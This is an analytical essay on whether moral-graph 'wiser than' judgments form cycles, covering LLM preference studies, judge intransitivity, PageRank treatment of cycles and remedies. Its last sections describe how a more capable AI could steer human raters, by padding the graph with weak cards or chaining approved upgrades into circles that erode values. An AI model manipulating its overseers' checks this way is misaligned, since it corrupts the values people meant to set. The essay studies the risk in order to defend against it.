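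*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking to the choices of each of seven recent models. The rankings passed checks for transitivity and predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices. According to the title, however, these preferences did not become incentives for the models. A consistent order in someone's answers may likewise tell us little about what guides their conduct, which matters for values cards because they are supposed to describe how people choose.

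Other researchers doubt that a single order lies behind the answers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses a stricter test than counting cycles. Suppose a model prefers X to Y 80% of the time, and Y to Z 80% of the time. If its choices reflected one underlying score per option plus random noise, it would prefer X to Z at least 80% of the time. But a model that follows the order X, Y, Z in 60% of its answers, Z, X, Y in 20%, and Y, Z, X in 20% would match the first two percentages and prefer X to Z only 60% of the time (own arithmetic). Its majority choices would still form a perfect order, so counting cycles would not reveal the other two orders. Every model in the study failed the stricter test on every dataset, and no single order with random noise could explain the failures.

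Averaging can hide even more inconsistency. *Do large language models rank moral values?* tested each of its five models on 12 sets of comparisons, covering six levels of severity in both presentation orders. In 36 of the 60 sets, a ranking could represent the model's choices, but in only 8 did the model follow that ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair. Changing only the presentation order changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 cases. Yet after the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a transitive order, and all four put physical care first and loyalty last. For three of those four, the averaged order matched none of the model's individual sets.

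Mazeika and colleagues defend averaging over the two presentation orders. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked option A in both orders, but it consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. They take always picking A as a way of expressing indifference, which averaging correctly turns into a tie. This explains close choices well, but it is harder to extend to Grok, whose ranking of seven principles almost reversed, unless Grok was close to indifferent about nearly all of them.

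### Cycles in judges and in training data

Developers often use language models as judges that pick the better of two answers. This resembles the moral graph more closely than choices between outcomes do, because the judge reads and evaluates two texts. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two such judges chose intransitively among sets of three answers to the same instruction.

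| Models that wrote the three answers | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clear differences in strength | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| All close in strength | 8.5% | 20.9% |

The weaker judge's choices were close to random. The stronger judge was intransitive about twice as often when the models were similar in strength, which suggests that a test with values cards should include cards of similar merit. A list that runs from an obviously foolish value to an obviously wise one would make raters look more consistent than they are.

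When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over all instructions, no cycles remained among the 20 models, which form 1,140 triads (own arithmetic). But the order partly reflected the length of the answers. Its correlation with a ranking by human voters rose from 85.4% to 96.4% after the researchers corrected for length. The human ranking came from a leaderboard that controls for style, which may explain part of the gain. Even so, this is the clearest case of a large, acyclic set of comparisons whose direction depended partly on something other than quality.

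Accuracy can also rise as consistency falls. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that LLM judges were more accurate but produced more cycles when they reasoned step by step before comparing two answers. Xu and colleagues also saw more cycles with step-by-step reasoning, although it reduced the judges' bias towards an answer's position. A rater who thinks harder about each pair of values may similarly judge better but contradict themselves more often.

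Human comparisons used to train language models could be a closer parallel, but measured rates of cycles in them are hard to find. A dataset with only two answers to each question cannot contain a cycle. The usual methods also give each answer a single score, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) argues that this prevents them from representing the cyclic patterns that often appear in feedback from different people.

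Some developers remove cycles before training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes human preferences as often intransitive, and corrects or gives less weight to comparisons that create cycles contradicting a trusted scoring model. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) filters cycles out of feedback from language models, assuming most come from random error, though it acknowledges that some may be real because one answer can be more accurate and another more creative. Like the filters in the moral graph, these methods produce consistent data whether or not the original judgments were consistent.

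### A study that could separate the five views

Researchers could choose seven cards in one context, such as advising someone in distress, which gives 21 pairs and 35 triads. Two writers, perhaps a person and a language model, would each write a story for every pair in both directions, making 84 stories. Each of 200 raters would judge one story per pair, with the writer and direction picked at random. They could call the move a gain in wisdom, a loss, or a parallel concern, or say they were unsure. A gain from A to B and a loss from B to A would both count as votes for the arrow A → B.

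In a second session some days later, raters would judge 18 of the pairs again. For nine pairs they would see the same story as before, and for the other nine the other author's story, told in the opposite direction. The 21 pairs can be divided into seven triads that share no pair, so each group of nine can consist of three complete triads, and the researchers could check whether a rater's cycle recurs. In total they would collect 7,800 judgments, about five times as many as in the 2023 trial (own arithmetic).

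The five views predict different results. The table assumes that raters make mistakes in 10% of their judgments, except for 0% in the second row and 30% in the third (own arithmetic).

| View | Circular triads within raters | Circular triads in the majority | Arrows that change: same story | Arrows that change: other author, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters share an order | 9% | almost none | 18% | 18% |
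| The stories decide | 25% | about 25%, on near-even votes | none | all |
| Single raters are inconsistent | 21% | few | 42% | 42% |
| Consistent raters disagree | 9% | possible, with shares adding up to at most 200% | 18% | 18% |
| "Wiser than" is not transitive | up to 73% in some triads | the same triads | 18% | 18% |

The second row describes raters who accept every story they read. Because the direction of each story is random, their arrows are random too. The same raters could have produced an almost acyclic graph in the 2023 trial, where GPT-4 chose the directions. Each of the 84 stories gets about 50 votes, so the votes will show it if the stories' authors differ in skill rather than in direction.

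The first and third columns of numbers can be used to check whether mistakes alone explain the cycles. If raters have a fixed order and err equally often on every pair, the share of changed answers is twice the share of circular triads. If mistakes are rarer on easy pairs, as they probably are, there will be even fewer cycles for the same number of changes. A share of circular triads more than half the share of changed answers would suggest that raters' judgments are actually circular, or that raters follow the stories.

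The study could not distinguish the last view from a mental shortcut that all raters share, such as Tversky's rule of ignoring small differences, because both would produce the same stable cycles. Researchers could show raters their own cycles and ask whether they still agreed with all three judgments. Standing by all three after reflection would support the view that "wiser than" is not transitive, while withdrawing one would support the shortcut explanation, though some raters might withdraw one only because being inconsistent is embarrassing. The first session has the opposite problem, since people who see seven cards repeatedly may remember their answers and try to be consistent. Mixing in stories about other values, as Tversky did with gambles, would make the answers harder to remember.

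### Checking what the order follows

Even a clear result in the first row would not show whether the raters had judged wisdom or length. The researchers could rank the seven cards by length, by how often people chose them, and by how familiar or moderate a separate group found them, and compare each ranking with the arrows. But with only seven cards, these comparisons would be weak evidence. If the arrows form a perfect order, a ranking must predict at least 17 of the 21 arrows to be significant at the 5% level, and an unrelated ranking would do so by chance 3.5% of the time. With ten unrelated rankings, at least one would reach that threshold about 30% of the time (own arithmetic).

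It would be better to change the cards. If adding words to the losing card without adding any criteria reversed an arrow, length would be responsible. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) uses this technique on AI assistants' answers, having a language model make an answer's tone politer while leaving every fact, number and mistake unchanged. Researchers could rewrite cards and stories in the same way to test the effect of polish. Moderation is harder to test, because making a value more moderate usually changes the value itself.

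Ruling out rival explanations one at a time can't establish that the order is one of wisdom. That takes an independent sign of wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues tried one. They identified 60 conversations in which a participant said she had had or considered an abortion, and treated this experience as a proxy for expertise. The card these women wrote most often, "Informed Autonomy", accounted for 22% of the conversations. As more participants joined, it rose to the top of a ranking based on the graph's arrows but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. This is some evidence that the arrows do not simply follow popularity. However, it concerns one card in one scenario, and GPT-4 wrote the stories behind the arrows. Its training as a helpful assistant may well have biased it towards informed autonomy too.

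### Which parts exist already

In the closest human study, participants judged which of two moral violations was worse. *Do large language models rank moral values?*, which followed that study's design, reports that the human participants' choices were transitive and that most participants ranked violations of physical care worst and violations of loyalty least wrong. This is better evidence of a shared moral order than the 2023 trial provides. But the human study combined answers about different situations, and the later results for language models show that combining answers can create an order. Judging one violation worse than another also differs from saying that a person has outgrown a value.

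Psychologists and economists have long asked people the same questions twice, mostly about gambles and public goods. Researchers have tested language models with complete sets of comparisons in both presentation orders, and have also tested the effects of length and tone. No published study appears to have asked people to compare every pair in a set of values cards, to judge the same move between values in both directions, or to read stories about that move by different authors.

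## What a ranking does with cycles

Developers can use a moral graph without waiting for such a study, because a ranking method will produce a winning value even when the graph contains cycles. Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, the method behind Google's early ranking of web pages, to pick the winning values for each context. How much a cycle's cause affects the trained model depends on where the cycle lies in the graph and how the ranking method treats it.

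### How weight flows along the arrows

Brandt and Fischer (2007), in *PageRank as a Weak Tournament Solution*, apply PageRank to any set of options that people have compared in pairs. An imaginary walker starts at one option and repeatedly moves to an option that beats the current one, choosing at random if there are several. At each step, the walker has a small chance, usually 15%, of jumping instead to an option picked at random from the whole set. An option's score is the share of time the walker spends on it.

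In a moral graph with n values, the score of a value v is

score(v) = 0.15/n + 0.85 × Σ score(u)/out(u),

where the sum covers every value u with an arrow to v, and out(u) is the number of arrows leaving u. The 0.85 is called the damping factor.

A vote for B over A also helps any value that raters judged wiser than B. Klingefjord and colleagues call this a "transitive vote" and compare it to filling a unique job. If everyone in the world voted directly for a candidate, the result would be an average choice, but if everyone referred the recruiter to the best person they know, the recruiter could follow the referrals to someone most people have never heard of.

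A small invented graph shows what this assumes. Its arrows are W → X → Y and V → Z, so Y and Z have each won one comparison. If every value gets a total of k from random jumps and from values with no outgoing arrows, then W and V score k, X and Z score 1.85k, and Y scores k + 0.85 × 1.85k, or 2.57k. The scores add up to 8.27k, so Y's share is 0.31 and Z's is 0.22 (own arithmetic). Y's whole lead comes from W → X, a comparison that did not involve Y. The lead is fair only if the raters who preferred X to W would also prefer Y to W.

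PageRank discounts indirect support. A value passes on 85% of its weight along a single arrow, 72% along two and 61% along three. But the discount is the same whether or not a chain is transitive, so it reduces the effect of wrongly assuming transitivity without detecting the error. The trial's evidence that expert values rise to the top depends on this indirect credit, since "Informed Autonomy" slipped slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes.

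### A winner that raters judged less wise

Now suppose the arrows are A → B, B → C, C → A and C → D. Raters judged D wiser than C, and they judged nothing wiser than D. Since no arrow leaves D, the method needs a rule for what happens to D's weight. In web ranking, the usual rule spreads it evenly over all pages. Each of the four values then gets a base amount k = 0.15/4 + 0.85d/4, where d is D's score. C has two outgoing arrows and splits its weight between A and D, so the four scores satisfy

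a = d = k + 0.425c, b = k + 0.85a, c = k + 0.85b.

The solution is about 0.31 for C, 0.26 for B, and 0.21 each for A and D (own arithmetic). C ranks first, although raters judged D wiser than C and C is the only value that lost more comparisons than it won. The walker keeps returning to the circle because half of the moves along C's arrows lead back to A, and a walker who reaches D then jumps to a random value, which is in the circle three times out of four.

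Brandt and Fischer call this treatment of unbeaten options "clearly undesirable" for choosing winners, because an unbeaten option can score lower than a member of a cycle. They instead let an unbeaten option keep its weight, which gives D a score of 0.64. They also let the damping factor approach 1, so that the result depends only on the comparisons, and in the limit D has all the weight. Changing the damping factor alone doesn't help, because if D's weight is still spread evenly, C wins with about 0.32 (own arithmetic).

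Klingefjord and colleagues do not say which rule they used, but they ignored the arrows of the one cycle they found. If we do the same here, only C → D is left. A, B and C each score k and D scores 1.85k, so D wins with 1.85/4.85, about 0.38. Deleting one arrow also breaks the cycle, but the winner then depends on which arrow we delete. The table gives the scores with D's weight spread evenly, except in the second row (our calculations).

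| Treatment | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all arrows | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.21 | C |
| Keep all arrows, D keeps its weight | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.64 | D |
| Delete all three arrows of the cycle | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.38 | D |
| Delete only C → A | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.37 | D |
| Delete only A → B | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.28 | C |
| Delete only B → C | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 | B |

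When we delete only A → B, the graph no longer contains a cycle, but C still wins narrowly. C splits its weight between A and D, and neither receives enough to overtake C. So a moral graph without cycles can still produce a winner that raters judged less wise than another value, if the developer uses the rule from web ranking.

Duplicate cards can also decide the winner of a cycle. In a simple cycle of three values, all three score the same. Brandt and Fischer give an example in which one of the three appears twice. The two copies split the weight that one would have received, so each gets a sixth while the other two values get a third each. If the system fails to merge two cards that express the same value, that value could lose for this reason alone.

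### Where a cycle affects training

Klingefjord and colleagues suggest two ways to train a model on the graph. The simpler one looks up the highest-ranking value for the context of each message, then has annotators or a language model rate how well possible replies follow it. A cycle lower in the ranking matters only if it changes which value comes out on top, and a wrong top value affects replies only in that context.

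The alternative uses the whole order. The developer generates replies that express each applicable value and trains a reward model, which gives each reply a single score, to prefer replies whose values rank higher. In the example with four values, PageRank would put C above A and D, so the reward model would learn the opposite of what raters said about two of the four arrows. Training directly on the arrows would not solve the problem, because single scores cannot represent a cycle.

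### What each remedy assumes

Deleting every arrow in a cycle makes sense if none of the votes behind it were about wisdom, which is how the graph's designers interpret cycles that come from power struggles. But if one careless majority caused the cycle, deleting a cycle of three arrows discards two good ones along with the bad one, and deleting a longer cycle discards more good arrows.

Deleting as few arrows as possible assumes that there is a true order and that most of the votes reflect it. In computer science, a minimum feedback arc set is the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle. Slater's rule chooses the values that can come out on top after such a set is removed. In the example, these are A, B and D, but not C.

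There is often more than one smallest repair. For *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, the blogger niplav wrote a program that turns a set of preferences into a complete ranking by adding and removing as few arrows as possible. For seven options, five of them in a cycle, it found 49 equally good rankings. The cycle can be cut in only five places, and the remaining variation comes from the two options outside it, which nobody had compared with most of the others (own arithmetic). In random graphs, the average number of equally good rankings rose from about 9 for four options to 21 for five and 40 for six.

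Counting the size of each majority usually settles such ties. Kemeny's rule picks the order that agrees with the most individual votes. If the votes are independent and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, this order is also the one most likely to have produced them. In the invented example, B beats A by 13 votes to 1, C beats B by 12 to 1, and A beats C by 9 to 5. The order C, B, A agrees with 13 + 12 + 5 = 30 votes, and the next best order agrees with 23. This is a sensible repair if the cycle came from too few votes or from inattention.

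Kemeny's rule is much less convincing when consistent raters disagree. In Condorcet's example with groups of 34, 33 and 33 raters, the largest group's order matches 168 of the 300 pairwise judgments, and the other two groups' orders match 166 each (own arithmetic). Following the rule would mean training everyone's model on the largest group's order because that group has one more member than each of the others, even though the other 66 raters are not mistaken.

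A developer can also treat the members of a cycle as tied. This suits values that are on a par, or a "wiser than" relation that really does run in a circle. Voting theorists often use the Smith set, the smallest set whose members each beat everything outside it, but this requires comparisons that a moral graph usually lacks. In the example, raters never compared D with A or B, so the Smith set contains all four values. The Schwartz set, which Brandt and Fischer use, is made up of the smallest sets whose members are not beaten by anything outside the set. In the example, it contains only D. But a tie can include very different values. If a spectrum of 26 values runs in a circle, all of them are tied, including the two at its ends.

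Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein survey other rules for cases without a clear best option. One of the simplest, Copeland's rule, subtracts each option's losses from its wins. D scores 1, A and B score 0, and C scores −1.

Separate models for separate groups fit Condorcet's example better, since each group has a consistent order of its own. But they would give up the Meaning Alignment Institute's aim of building one model that people across parties and cultures would consider wise, which was partly meant to avoid a race to the bottom among many differently tuned models in marketing and politics. It is also hard to infer who belongs to which group from three judgments per person, and separate models would not resolve a cycle within one rater's own judgments.

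Voting treats the raters' disagreement as a dispute that one side must win. If each of the 100 raters votes once for the value they consider wisest, A wins with 34 votes, although 66 raters think C is wiser than A. Voting theorists have also designed lotteries for such cases. In a cycle of three values, each value's chance of being chosen is proportional to the majority's margin in the comparison between the other two. The margins here are 34, 34 and 32, so A and C would each have a 34% chance and B 32% (own arithmetic). A lottery is fairer to the groups, but people might reasonably object to a model whose values were chosen by a draw.

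The last option is to leave the choice open, as Klingefjord and colleagues do with contested pairs. They describe the resulting graph as pluralistic. Leaving the choice open avoids claiming an order that raters do not share, but the model still has to respond, and its earlier training will determine which value it follows.

A developer who doesn't know why a cycle arose can try several remedies and see whether the winner changes. In the example, D is unbeaten under nearly all of them. Asking raters about the two missing pairs could confirm D as the winner, since it is the only value that could still beat all the others. If they confirm it, the cause of the cycle doesn't affect the winner. The cause matters when the cycle is at the top of the graph, because each remedy can then pick a different value.

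### Upgrades from a more capable system

Cycles and intransitive chains could matter more if a superintelligent AI extended the graph, as its designers hope. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that people, or weaker systems under human supervision, could check the new arrows. Their evidence, which concerns only single arrows, is that raters could judge stories about changes they had not gone through themselves, and that participants endorsed values others had judged wiser than their own.

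The Meaning Alignment Institute's condition is that a series of sound upgrades must not lead to a biased or bizarre graph. Checking arrows one at a time could expose bad reasoning behind an upgrade, but it cannot show that the graph meets this condition, which depends on how the arrows combine.

The graph can become biased without containing a cycle or a false arrow. In the graph with the arrows W → X → Y and V → Z, Y wins with 2.57k against 1.85k for Z. If a system adds a card that is plainly less wise than Z, and raters correctly approve the arrow from it to Z, Z's score rises to k + 0.85k + 0.85k, or 2.7k (own arithmetic). Z now wins, although nobody has compared it with Y or changed their mind about either. A system that prefers Z could honestly keep adding such cards indefinitely. Website owners have long used a similar trick, creating pages that link to the one they want to promote.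 Merging duplicates would catch copies, but not new cards that express slightly different poor values.

A chain of endorsed steps can also return to its start, as in the example of Plain Speaking, Patient Listening and Practical Help. If the system proposes these three upgrades in turn, raters may approve each one. The log of approved upgrades would then look like steady progress, even though the system was going in a circle. Refusing any arrow that closes a cycle would prevent this, but the value that ends up on top would then depend on the order of proposals, which the system chooses.

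A chain that never returns to its start can be worse than a cycle, because small losses add up, as in the steps that led from scripture to reflection. The longer the chain, the weaker the evidence its approved steps give that the last value is better than the first.

### A comparison with money pumps

The money pump is a well-known argument in philosophy and economics that cyclic preferences are irrational. Suppose a woman owns A and prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. A trader offers to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A, charging her a dollar each time. If she accepts each trade because she prefers what she gets, she ends up with A again and is three dollars poorer. niplav has such cases in mind when describing inconsistent preferences as "reliably exploitable".

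One reply is that she would foresee the later trades. If refusing an offer ends the trading, then when she holds B, she knows that accepting C will lead her to pay for A too, and she prefers keeping B. So she buys B and stops, having paid one dollar for something she prefers to what she had.

Defenders of the argument can design offers that work on someone who looks ahead. She prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, even if A comes with a small fee. She can pay the fee and take A now, or wait. If she waits, she can take C, or wait again and choose between A and B for free. She knows that she would choose B at the end, so she would take C at the second step. Since waiting would get her C, she pays for A now, although she could have had it for free by waiting twice.

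Critics can answer that she should make a plan and keep to it, or that she should compare all three options together instead of in pairs. They can also reply that even a successful pump proves only that acting on cyclic preferences loses money, not that any of her three judgments is false. I find this last reply persuasive for "wiser than", because whether a cycle of values contains an error depends on what wisdom is, and the trader's profit is not evidence about that.

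The money-pump argument is more useful as a warning about procedures. The pump is harmful because the trader charges a fee, whereas a cycle in which nothing is lost only wastes effort. Repeated upgrading could also cause losses. Suppose the Plain Speaking card lists four things to attend to, and raters would still judge it wiser than Practical Help if it listed only three. A system could propose the three-item version as the last step of the cycle. Raters would reject a direct move from the full card to the shorter one, but they would approve all three steps that lead there. The system could repeat this, shortening the card each time, until it no longer seemed wiser than Practical Help.

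The replies to the money pump argument do not protect a moral graph. Someone who looks ahead can refuse a trade, but raters see only three stories each and don't know what the system will propose next. A cycle can also form without any rater having cyclic preferences, because different raters can approve different arrows. The system chooses the sequence of proposals, as the trader does in the money pump, whether or not it was designed to exploit anyone.

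Raters could get some of this foresight by also comparing each new value with the first one. For a chain of ten upgrades, this adds 9 comparisons to the original 10. At 15 votes per comparison, that is 135 votes on top of the original 150. Comparing every pair among the 11 values would take 55 comparisons, or 825 votes (own arithmetic).

Such a check could also block real progress. The parent who prizes an obedient child might reject a value that they would accept after understanding why the child was quiet. Klingefjord and colleagues define "wiser" from the point of view of someone who has learned to choose by the new value, so an objection from someone who hasn't learned it doesn't settle whether the change is progress. Approval from someone who has learned it doesn't settle this either, because in a cycle people at every value approve of leaving it for the next.

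Researchers could separate these cases by showing some raters only the first and last cards of a chain, with one story connecting them, and showing others every step in order before asking about the whole chain. If only the second group approved, the steps would have either taught them something or worn down their resistance, and testing chains in reverse could help show which. If raters who saw every step still objected to where the chain ended, it would fail the institute's condition even though each arrow had passed.
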